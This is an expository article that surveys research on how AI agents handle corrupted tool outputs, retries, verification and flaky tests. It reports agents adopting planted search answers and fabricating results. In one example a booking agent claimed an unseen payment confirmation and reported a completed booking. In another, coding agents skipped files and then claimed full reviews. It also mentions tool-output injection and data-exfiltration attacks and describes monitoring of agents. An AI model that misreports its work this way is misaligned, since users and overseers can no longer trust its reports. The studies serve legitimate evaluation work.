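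Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in less than 15% of adopting runs. This doesn't show that they noticed conflicts less often, because OpenAI's interface provides only summaries of their reasoning.

Agents rarely told users about their doubts. Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted planted content warned the user about it. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted planted content. Without that model, the overall rate was 1.5%. In the revenue case, the lender would usually see $412 million in the spreadsheet with no sign that the agent had questioned it.

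Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models just after the code executor's first reply, using only runs in which the model accepted the number. The classifiers distinguished correct outputs from corrupted ones almost perfectly, so the models had information about the error that they did not use in their answers.

### Could another call have exposed the error?

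In the search experiment, an agent could not have found the right answer by searching more, however many websites it read. Each question had one planted answer, and the rewriting model put it into every set of results, whatever the query. If no result addressed the question, the model added the planted answer to the most relevant one. The researchers also excluded any result that still contained the correct answer.

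Asking the sub-agent again was equally useless, since it returned identical text.

The code executor, by contrast, multiplied its output by a factor that stayed the same throughout a problem. Repeating a call therefore produced the same wrong number, but a different calculation could reveal the fault. If the factor is 1.3, the tool returns 234 for 12 × 15 instead of 180. If the agent then checks by asking for 234 ÷ 15, it gets 20.28 instead of 12. A simple sum could also reveal the fault, since the tool would return 5.2 for 2 + 2.

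The 68.0% adoption rate for search therefore doesn't measure how often agents fail to check. An agent that searched again, found only agreement and accepted the answer had made a reasonable check that could not succeed. Trusting search over memory is also sensible when a fact may have changed since the model's training. That reason is weaker for facts that never change, yet the override rate for those was still 53.9%. An agent that can't resolve a conflict can still tell the user about it, so the shortage of warnings is a clearer failing than the adoption rate.

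*SSCBench* (2026), which examines what fault-injection tests can establish, makes the same distinction more generally. Two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same wrong answer, even though later calls would have exposed the error in only one of them.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading search results affect answers to multi-step questions. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, scored 44.8 with reliable search and 22.3 with no evidence. It scored 9.5 when searches kept returning plausible but wrong passages, and 39.1 when an early result was misleading but later searches could return correct passages. The higher score in the last case does not necessarily mean that the agent was deliberately checking, because such questions often take several searches anyway.

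### When a working check was available

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, corrupting at most one tool result in each attempt. They also gave the agents a check that could expose the error. In one version, the agent could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. In another, it could call a tool that tested the result by a different operation, such as substituting a solution back into an equation.

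Agents called the reviewer in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the testing tool in 19 of 55. Their final answers were right in 25 of those 26 trials. They also checked informally, by repeating a calculation or trying another method. Counting these informal checks, agents checked in 68.5% of trials with the reviewer available and 74.5% with the testing tool. Overall, 76 of 78 checked trials ended in the right answer, compared with 12 of 31 unchecked ones. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit of checking, because agents may check mainly when an error is easy to spot.

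*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks involving files, databases and web requests. Every task had another way to get the information. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%). In 27.8% of those 554 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. One agent received half the rows of a file, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the right figure was 48,750.

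The 91% figure is only a rough measure of missing checks. Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, so the useful check was the alternative route, which the figure doesn't count. Also, in 84 of the 609 runs the fault left the data unchanged, so there was no error to find.

Agents handled visible failures much better than partial data. They fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data but only 15.3% of runs in which the system refused access. After a refusal, they usually reported that they couldn't get the data. To test whether the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues changed only that content and kept the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, compared with 16.0% of runs with a message saying that the data was unavailable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites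 another experiment in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

Tool designers can expose problems that a tool's output would otherwise hide. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but omitted details such as limits on the number of results. In one test, models assigned to verify answers accepted wrong ones 90 times out of 90. When the tool's output included the missing facts, the models rejected the wrong answers all 90 times.

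### Checking finished work

Agents that work through a computer's command line check their own finished work almost every time. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 89 tasks, using a basic prompt that didn't ask them to test their solutions. After completing a solution, the models ran some check on it in 99.53% of cases. Programmers normally test a program before delivering it, which may explain why agents do so readily, but there is no similar occasion for checking a plausible search result in the middle of a task.

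The checks detected 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

An agent can build the same mistake into both its work and its test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent had built the same error or unvalidated assumption into both the program and the calculations used to test it.

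Agents also accept checks that don't address the doubt. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents should sometimes not act, the evidence implied implausible movements between places. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only the times, and treated its approval as conclusive.

An agent's claim to have checked something is also weak evidence that it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files.

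### Telling agents to check

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions, adding one at a time to the prompts of six models. COMPARE told the agent to compare the tool's result with its own knowledge and the task's requirements. VERIFY told it to respond to a conflict by running one substantially different check to look for independent counterevidence. DISCLOSE told it to report conflicting claims to the user and say which one it had used. In the table, "accuracy" means accuracy when the tools returned correct information.

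| Prompt | Search adoption | Search accuracy | Sub-agent adoption | Sub-agent accuracy | Code adoption | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| COMPARE | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| VERIFY | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| DISCLOSE | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

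COMPARE reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct information. Nearly all the lost accuracy in search came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with planted answers, this model received a planted answer on only 204 of 418 questions under COMPARE, compared with 381 under VERIFY. It had probably stopped searching on many of the remaining questions.

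VERIFY barely reduced accuracy, but it cut adoption of the planted search answer only from 75.4% to 70.0%. The follow-up search returned the same answer, so this result provides little evidence of how well the instruction would work with a source that could disagree. With the code executor, where a different calculation could expose the fault, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%. On average, though, COMPARE did nearly as well as VERIFY with the code executor, even though it didn't ask for another check.

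VERIFY also applies only when the agent notices a conflict. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit when they told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it rose from 38% to 40%.

Reliability labels had a small effect. When Yang and colleagues marked every altered search result as "low" reliability and told agents to consider the label, agents still adopted the results 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% under a "high" label. The named source made little difference: agents adopted 72.2% of results labeled Reuters and 72.0% of those labeled Reddit. When the prompt didn't tell agents to consider the labels, no label had a clear average effect.

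Training three of the models produced mixed results. The most consistent method trained a model to prefer, from a pair of responses to the same false result, the one that resisted it. This lowered adoption of false results in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that largest drop also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when results were correct. Training on examples of successful searches raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption rate by about 12 points and cut its accuracy by 11. Rewarding correct answers largely preserved accuracy but increased adoption in two models. The training sets were small, with 327 preference pairs and at most 258 successful examples, so larger ones might do better.

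In Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's experiment, requiring a check worked better than offering one. When the system made agents reconsider before accepting their answers, all 55 corrupted trials ended correctly. Without any added check, Haiku got 72.4% right and Sonnet 81.5%. The required check caused a false alarm in one of 31 uncorrupted trials for each model, but neither changed the final answer. The test was easy, however, because the models could have solved the problems without tools. The fault also affected only one call, so the 11 agents that repeated the call received the correct value.

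Kaynar and colleagues instead added a monitor, which combined a stronger language model with code that compared the agent's answer with the tool results. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but supervision alone required 6.4 extra model calls per run. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so comparing them can't show that the rest are missing.

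## When does repeating the same call help?

Repeating a call can correct an error only if the error's cause can change between attempts. Suppose an agent asks a database for the machinery maker's latest filing, and each request fails independently with probability f. The chance that k requests all fail is f to the power k. If f is 0.2, two requests both fail 4% of the time, and three all fail 0.8% of the time. But if the agent's password has expired, every request fails, however many times the agent retries.

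The agent usually doesn't know which situation it is in. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the database has a persistent fault that makes every request fail, and that otherwise each request fails with probability 0.2. The chance that k requests all fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k, which never drops below 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a persistent fault rises with each failure, and after k failures it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k).

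| Failures in a row | Chance of that many failures | Probability of a persistent fault | Chance that the next request works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 24% | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 87% | 11% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 97% | 2% |

The first retry is worth making here, but after three failures the agent should try another method or tell the user. More retries are reasonable when a service is less reliable. If temporary faults made 60% of requests fail, three failures would raise the probability of a persistent fault only to 20%.

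These figures assume temporary failures are independent. But a server that is too busy now will probably still be too busy a tenth of a second later, so an immediate retry is less likely to work than the table suggests.

Repetition can also expose random errors in values. If a tool misreads a scanned number 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, exactly one of two readings will be wrong 18% of the time, and the agent will see that they don't match. Both will be wrong only 1% of the time.

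### Retrying after an error message

*AgentCheck*, the workbench for testing agents against faulty tools, shows how much depends on the kind of fault. It replaces one tool response with a faulty one and checks how the agent handles it. To pass, the agent often only has to report the problem instead of inventing a result. The workbench has 12 fault types, with ten scenarios for each:

- Four affect the running of the tool: timeouts, server errors, refusals of permission and renamed fields.
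- Four affect the data: stale values, conflicting values, answers to a different question and empty results.
- Four are attacks: hidden instructions in a tool's output, hidden instructions in its description, fabricated facts and attempts to make the agent send out private data.

Five agents passed between 77 and 105 of the 120 scenarios. All of them did worst on the data faults, where the strongest agent overall passed 29 of 40 scenarios and the weakest passed 13.

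The researchers then gave the weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a wrapper that automatically repeated failed calls. A wrapper is software that sits between an agent and its tools.

| Fault | Passed without retries (of 10) | Passed with retries (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 |
| Conflicting values | 6 | 7 |
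| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries barely affected the data faults, because a stale or empty result gives the wrapper no error to react to.

The perfect score on refused permissions is misleading. A real refusal usually lasts until someone changes the account's rights, but *AgentCheck* puts the fault into only one call, so a second attempt gets the true response. The experiment therefore tests retries only against temporary faults.

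Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance. Without retries, the same agent passed eight server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only five in this one. Adding a filter against hidden instructions, which should have no effect on server errors, also raised the number passed from five to ten. The result for timeouts is more reliable, since the agent passed three scenarios without retries in both comparisons.

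### When the action worked but the reply got lost

An action can succeed even when the agent gets an error message. For example, a bank's server may process an agent's invoice payment just before the connection breaks. The agent sees a timeout, and if it tries again, it pays twice. Repeating a search doesn't carry this risk, because a search changes nothing.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes four ways a tool's reply can differ from what happened. A timeout can follow a completed action. An update can take time to become visible, so a check made too soon finds the old state. A server can report success after doing only part of the job. Another process can change a record after the agent last read it, so an action based on the old version fails.

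Their remedy is a wrapper that makes a postcondition check, which means reading the state of the world to see whether the action took effect, before it repeats anything. For the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The wrapper sends the payment request with a unique key.
2. If the bank confirms the payment, the wrapper reports success. If the bank clearly rejects it, the wrapper reports failure and doesn't retry.
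3. If the reply is ambiguous, as with a timeout, the wrapper waits and then reads the account's list of payments.
4. If the payment is on the list, the wrapper reports success. If it is definitely missing, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If the list is inconclusive, the wrapper waits longer and looks again.
5. After a set number of attempts, the wrapper gives up and reports failure.

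The check must cover the whole intended result. For example, if an agent adds an invoice to a spreadsheet, checking only that the row exists would miss a wrong amount. The check must also allow for an inconclusive outcome, because a payment may take a few seconds to appear. In the published pseudocode, the wrapper stops after its last retry without reading the result, so a working version should check once more before reporting failure.

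Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation with a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest of three fault levels, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and the other three types of fault had probabilities of 10% to 25%. The agent did each task 25 times at each level, with and without the wrapper.

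At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. It also raised the success rate in the customer task from 64% to 100%. Duplicates fell at the lower levels too, and the reduction was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons.

The comparison favours the wrapper because the agent without it was told to retry failed calls without checking first. An agent left to its own judgement might do better. The remaining duplicates show that the check can be wrong too. If it reads a copy of the database that hasn't been updated yet, it will miss a completed action.

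In a separate test at the middle fault level, Mansoor and colleagues compared three versions of the agent on the customer task. The version that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in about 42%. A version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and produced duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but most of the benefit clearly came from checking.

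### Keys, waiting and load

An agent can safely repeat an idempotent call without a check, because making the call several times leaves the world in the same state as making it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but sending a welcome message is not.

An idempotency key can make the second kind of call safe to repeat as well. The agent's software attaches the key to the request, and the server stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of acting again. This works only if the server supports idempotency keys. Without them, two requests can overlap and both take effect, even if the agent checks first.

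Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. The software should calculate it once and keep it for every retry. If it recalculated the key each time, the key would change whenever the language model reworded a welcome message or the retry fell in the next block of time, and the customer would get two messages. But if a user deliberately made two identical payments within one block, only the first would go through.

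Most retry systems also use backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This gives a temporary fault time to clear, makes the attempts closer to independent, and limits the load on the server. If every client retries up to three times, a healthy server receives one request per task, one that fails half its requests receives almost two, and one that fails all of them receives four. Retries therefore add the most work when the server is least able to handle it, and can prolong the overload that caused them.

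The load multiplies if several layers retry. If an agent makes a call four times and a wrapper tries each call four times, the server receives 16 requests. Hidden retries also mislead the agent about the fault. In the example at the start of this section, the chance that the fault is persistent is 21% after one failed attempt, but 97% if the wrapper has already made four failed attempts before reporting an error. An error message should therefore include the number of attempts.

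### Checking that an action took effect

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and assume an action worked. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, describes an agent that had to book a flight through a web browser and add it to the user's calendar.

The agent reached the payment page and clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool's output included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed, but the agent only waited. It then said it could see a payment confirmation message, although no tool output contained one. A later snapshot still showed the payment form and the "Pay" button. The agent clicked something else, waited again without taking a snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with a reservation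 number and a "confirmed" status, and told the user that the booking was complete.

Repeating the click would have been a poor way to resolve the doubt, since the first click might have worked. The agent needed a postcondition check, such as a snapshot of the confirmation page or, better, a look at the airline's list of reservations. A payment form still on the screen suggests that the payment failed, but a slow page could look the same, so the agent should have treated the result as unknown until it found the reservation.

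This agent ignored the tool's advice to take a snapshot and then ignored the snapshot it eventually received, so another instruction to check might not have helped. Software that blocked the creation of a calendar event until it had found the reservation would have been a stronger safeguard.

### What reruns reveal about flaky tests

Programmers have long dealt with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of projects on Travis, a service that tests code automatically, in which 13% of failures were flaky. On these figures, a programmer or agent who knows only that a test failed should assume the failure is real.

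The obvious way to check a test result is to rerun the test. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined about 4.9 million builds, which are automatic runs that compile and test a program, from 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran 52,610 of these, excluding builds that had only been waiting for a security approval, and 67.7% of the rerun builds were flaky, meaning that their outcome changed between runs. Developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect, so this percentage can't be applied to all failures. Of the flaky builds, 29% needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and some needed as many as 20. A second failure is therefore weak evidence that a fault is permanent. The reruns used more than 31 years of computing time.

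Many reruns can still miss a rare fault. If a test fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) uses this formula to show that a thousand runs have a 63% chance of exposing a test that fails once in a thousand runs, but less than a 10% chance if it fails once in ten thousand.

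Some faults appear only under certain conditions, so rerunning a test on the same machine may never reveal them. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, 100 times each, on different hardware. Only 49 gave inconsistent results. Adding a second method, Shaker, which puts the machine under stress, raised the total to 62.

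Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters with shared causes, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. When an agent sees a dozen tests fail at once, the cause may therefore be a single network problem, and a dozen passes on the next run may only show that the network has recovered.

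### Rerunning until the test passes

According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a common way to handle flaky tests is to rerun a failed test and accept the code if any rerun passes. This favours the result the programmer wants.

Suppose a test fails 20% of the time on sound code, because of a slow network, and 80% of the time on code with a certain timing bug. If the agent initially thinks its code is equally likely to be sound or buggy, one passing run raises the probability that the code is sound to 80%.

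Now suppose the agent runs the test up to five times and stops at the first pass. Sound code will almost always pass at least once, but buggy code will too in 67% of cases. If the agent learns only that the test passed within five runs, the probability that the code is sound rises to just 60%.

If the test failed four times before it passed, the four failures outweigh the one pass, and the probability that the code is sound is only 1.5%. Stopping at the first pass doesn't bias the conclusion if the agent keeps and weighs every result, but reporting the pass without the failures does.

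*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes a test of a cryptocurrency trading site that failed 44 times and passed three times on the same version of the code. It failed when price data took more than 90 seconds to arrive. If the runs were independent, an agent that ran the test 20 times would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one pass. If the agent accepted any pass, it would probably approve a feature that hardly ever worked.

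The same bias can affect any repeated call. An agent that expects revenue of $412 million and rereads a blurred table until it gets that figure has learned very little. Repeated attempts at a repair carry a similar risk. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a system for repairing flaky tests at Uber, gives a language model up to 18 chances to repair each test, because the model may fail once and succeed later with the same information. This is sensible if a reliable check identifies the working repairs. But a check that wrongly passed 5% of bad repairs, independently each time, would pass at least one of 18 bad repairs 60% of the time.

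### How coding agents handle failing tests

Coding agents often blame a failing test on something other than their own work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents extend software features over several stages, on 73 tasks. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran failed. The agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of those stages, but it had run the same test on the code from before the stage began in only 23 of the 321.

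Many of these dismissals may have been right. The agents had presumably fixed the failures they recognised as their own, and 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test still passed the researchers' hidden tests of the new behaviour, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing test. But without running the failing test on the old code, the agents had little basis for dismissing the failure. Running it there is more informative than repeating it on the new code, because a failure on the old code shows that the new code isn't needed to produce it. If the test is flaky, the agent should run it several times on both versions, since a single failure on the old code could be chance.

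Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, found that in 50% to 83% of tasks, four combinations of agent software and model reran identical tests without changing the code. In one task, Claude Code ran the same test incorrectly eight times and got the same missing-module error each time. Agents commonly reran tests because they didn't know how a project runs its tests, lost part of the output, or got stuck on a diagnosis. An agent can recover lost output by rerunning a test, but it can't learn the right command that way.

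Agents may also be adding flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) automatically scanned test code and flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as potentially flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written tests. The scan looks for risky patterns, such as random values, so these aren't rates of confirmed flakiness.

Asking a language model whether a test is flaky can't replace running the test. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models changed up to 25% of their answers when researchers repeated the question.

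### How much searches and answers vary

Repeating a search is more likely to give a new result than rerunning a fixed program, because the agent may choose different queries and the search engine may return different pages. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. They asked it 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether it found the page known to contain the answer each time.

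A single run found the page 61.5% of the time. Over ten runs, the agent found it at least once for 69.4% of questions, every time for 50.9%, and never for 31%. If every question had had the same 61.5% chance on each independent run, ten runs would have found nearly every page at least once, but fewer than 1% of pages every time.

About 80% of the misses were therefore persistent, meaning they were on questions where all ten runs missed the page. Repeating the whole search up to nine more times could have corrected only about a fifth of the misses. The agent might still have answered some of these questions correctly from other pages.

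Repeating the same call helped expose unstable answers. A language model judged that about 24% of the pairs of answers to the same question differed in substance. These differences most often came from the search, especially from how many queries the agent sent at the start. But in 185 pairs, the answers contained directly contradictory claims even though both runs followed the same search steps.

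Open-ended research varies much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave the same cybersecurity prompt ten times to Google's deep research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. They measured the overlap between two reports by dividing the number of items that appeared in both by the number of distinct items across the two. The median overlap was 0.12 for the people, organisations, products and other things named in the reports, and just over 0.01 for the web pages cited. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports would share only one or two. The study covers one prompt, and results on other topics may vary less.

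*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of AI search on Reddit, also found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources but produced similarly worded answers. This agreement does not necessarily corroborate the answer, because the model may have been likely to give it whatever it retrieved, and the pages may have copied one another.

Search results also change over time. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that 100 queries sent to Google twice, about a week apart, returned noticeably different results. So a later search can find evidence that an earlier one missed, such as a newly published filing.

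Agents' work on longer tasks also varies between runs. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), two runs of the same coding agent both succeeded or both failed on only 80% to 88% of tasks, depending on the model.

### When repeats are bound to agree

Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, can make its output more consistent. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word. In practice, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one word and then everything after it, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that about 24% of repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave distinct outputs at temperature zero. That figure includes outputs that differed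 only in wording.

According to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, the remaining variation at temperature zero is limited to questions where two options are nearly tied for the model. If repeated calls give substantively different answers, the agent has a good reason to look further, while matching answers indicate that the model has a clear preference, which could still be wrong.

A fixed seed makes agreement even less informative. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so two runs with the same seed, input and software should make the same choices. The second answer will then match the first even if the first is wrong, so it adds no more support than a copy of a web page adds to the original. Different seeds can reveal random errors, but repeated readings of one source can still provide only limited support.

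Caches have the same effect on tools. When *AgentCheck* reran 36 scenarios with stored tool responses, every scenario had the same outcome as before. This is useful for testing, because any difference between two runs must then come from the fault the researchers added. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), a benchmark paper for search agents, recommends storing search results so that later researchers can test their agents on the same material.

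Repeating a call to check a fact doesn't help if the tool returns a stored response, so the agent should request a fresh copy if the tool allows it. If the tool doesn't show whether an answer came from a cache, the agent can't count a matching repeat answer as a second observation.

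## When does a different tool give an independent answer?

A second tool is a useful check on the first to the extent that their errors have different causes. Suppose an agent asks two financial data services for the machinery maker's revenue, and each service is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and the agent will usually notice because the wrong numbers differ. But if a common supplier sends both services the same wrong figure 2% of the time, and their other errors are unrelated, the agent will get matching wrong figures about 2% of the time. Better software at either service wouldn't change that, and neither would adding a third service that buys from the same supplier.

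### Pairs an agent can use

A language model that multiplies two numbers without a tool can drop a carry, which a program won't do. If their answers agree, that is good evidence that the multiplication is right. But the model also wrote the program, chose the formula and copied in the numbers. If it copied a company's nine-month revenue from a table instead of the quarterly revenue, both calculations will start from the wrong number. To catch that mistake, the model has to check the table again or compare the revenue with figures it didn't use, such as the sum of the divisions' quarterly revenues.

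A database record and a web page can also fail in different ways. A reporter can mistype a figure that a database imports automatically, and a database can file a figure under the wrong heading. But many web pages take their numbers from a database. If the stock-data page uses the feed the agent has just queried, a match shows only that the page displays the feed correctly.

A regulator's official interface is a good check on a search snippet, the few lines of text that a search engine shows under a link. The snippet may be out of date or cut off the words "nine months ended". The snippet is a poor check on the interface, though, because the agent would normally believe the interface if the two differed. Neither can reveal an error in the filing itself.

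### Search engines and their indexes

A search engine stores a record of the pages its software has visited, called an index, and ranks pages from it for each query. Engines with separate indexes can differ in what they store and how they rank it. Two products that share an index differ only in ranking and presentation, so a page missing from one is probably missing from the other.

The name of a search product doesn't show whose index it uses. In 2025, DuckDuckGo took most of its web links from Microsoft's Bing and Startpage took its results from Google, while Brave and Mojeek ran their own indexes. Some search APIs, such as SerpApi, return Google's results. These arrangements change, so anyone who gives an agent two search tools should ask both suppliers where their results come from. Even tools with separate indexes can return copies of the same article.

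If two search engines return very different pages, the agent has more material to compare, but the small overlap also suggests that it may have missed a lot. Suppose each engine finds 36 relevant pages and only six appear in both lists. The second engine has found one sixth of the first engine's pages. If it has also found one sixth of all relevant pages, there are about 216 in total. Together the engines have found 66, so about 150 are missing from both lists.

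Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many turn up in both. Chang and Zhang apply the method to AI agents that nominate items for an expert to judge. They prove that if an item found by one agent is no less likely to be found by the other, the number both agents miss is at least the product of the two unshared counts divided by the shared count, here 30 × 30/6 = 150. Engines that both favour popular pages meet this condition, and would miss more than 150. The condition may fail for engines with different specialities, such as news and company filings, which could share very few results and still find nearly everything between them.

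The calculation also requires a count of relevant pages. Two engines may show different first pages of results merely because they rank the same good pages differently.

### Programs that failed together

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether separately built tools fail independently. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If versions written independently also fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong.

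Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, about 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were forbidden to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already gone through several million tests.

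The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

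Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is sound in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that this angle can be either zero or 180 degrees. This oversight caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the common faults, and each of those faults involved students from both universities.

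Other versions failed together without having the same fault. Knight and Leveson later explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, could cause failures on the same input. Some inputs were harder to handle than others. An agent's tools can also fail together this way. For example, a badly laid-out filing may cause errors in both a program that extracts tables and a language model that reads the page, for different reasons.

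### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers' methods were too casual and that the programs were too small and too lightly tested. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

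Around 1990 Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. They said the Los Angeles group had published no analysis of coincident failures for that experiment. They also rejected the charge that their programs were of poor quality. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the one earlier Los Angeles study with a published individual failure rate reported 27%, although its inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. Finally, they disputed that a longer specification made programs more diverse, because the 64-page Los Angeles specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers fewer ways to differ.

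Their best evidence was a later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, tested on 921,000 inputs. One of the critics took part in the study, which used a development method close to the one the critics preferred. It also rejected independence.

Another objection, from one of the former students, was that a voting system fails only if most versions produce similar errors, because different errors don't form a majority. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but for an agent filling in a spreadsheet, two different wrong answers are much less harmful than two identical ones, because the agent can see that something is wrong and hold back.

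In the 1986 experiment, majority voting among three versions still helped: the vote failed on about 0.004% of inputs, nearly 20 times less often than a single version. If versions with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about one time in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single version. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

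In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents. They gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Twenty-one of the programs failed the acceptance test. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, compares the two experiments, each of which used a million inputs.

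| Programs | Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | Inputs with two or more failures, observed |
|---|---|---|
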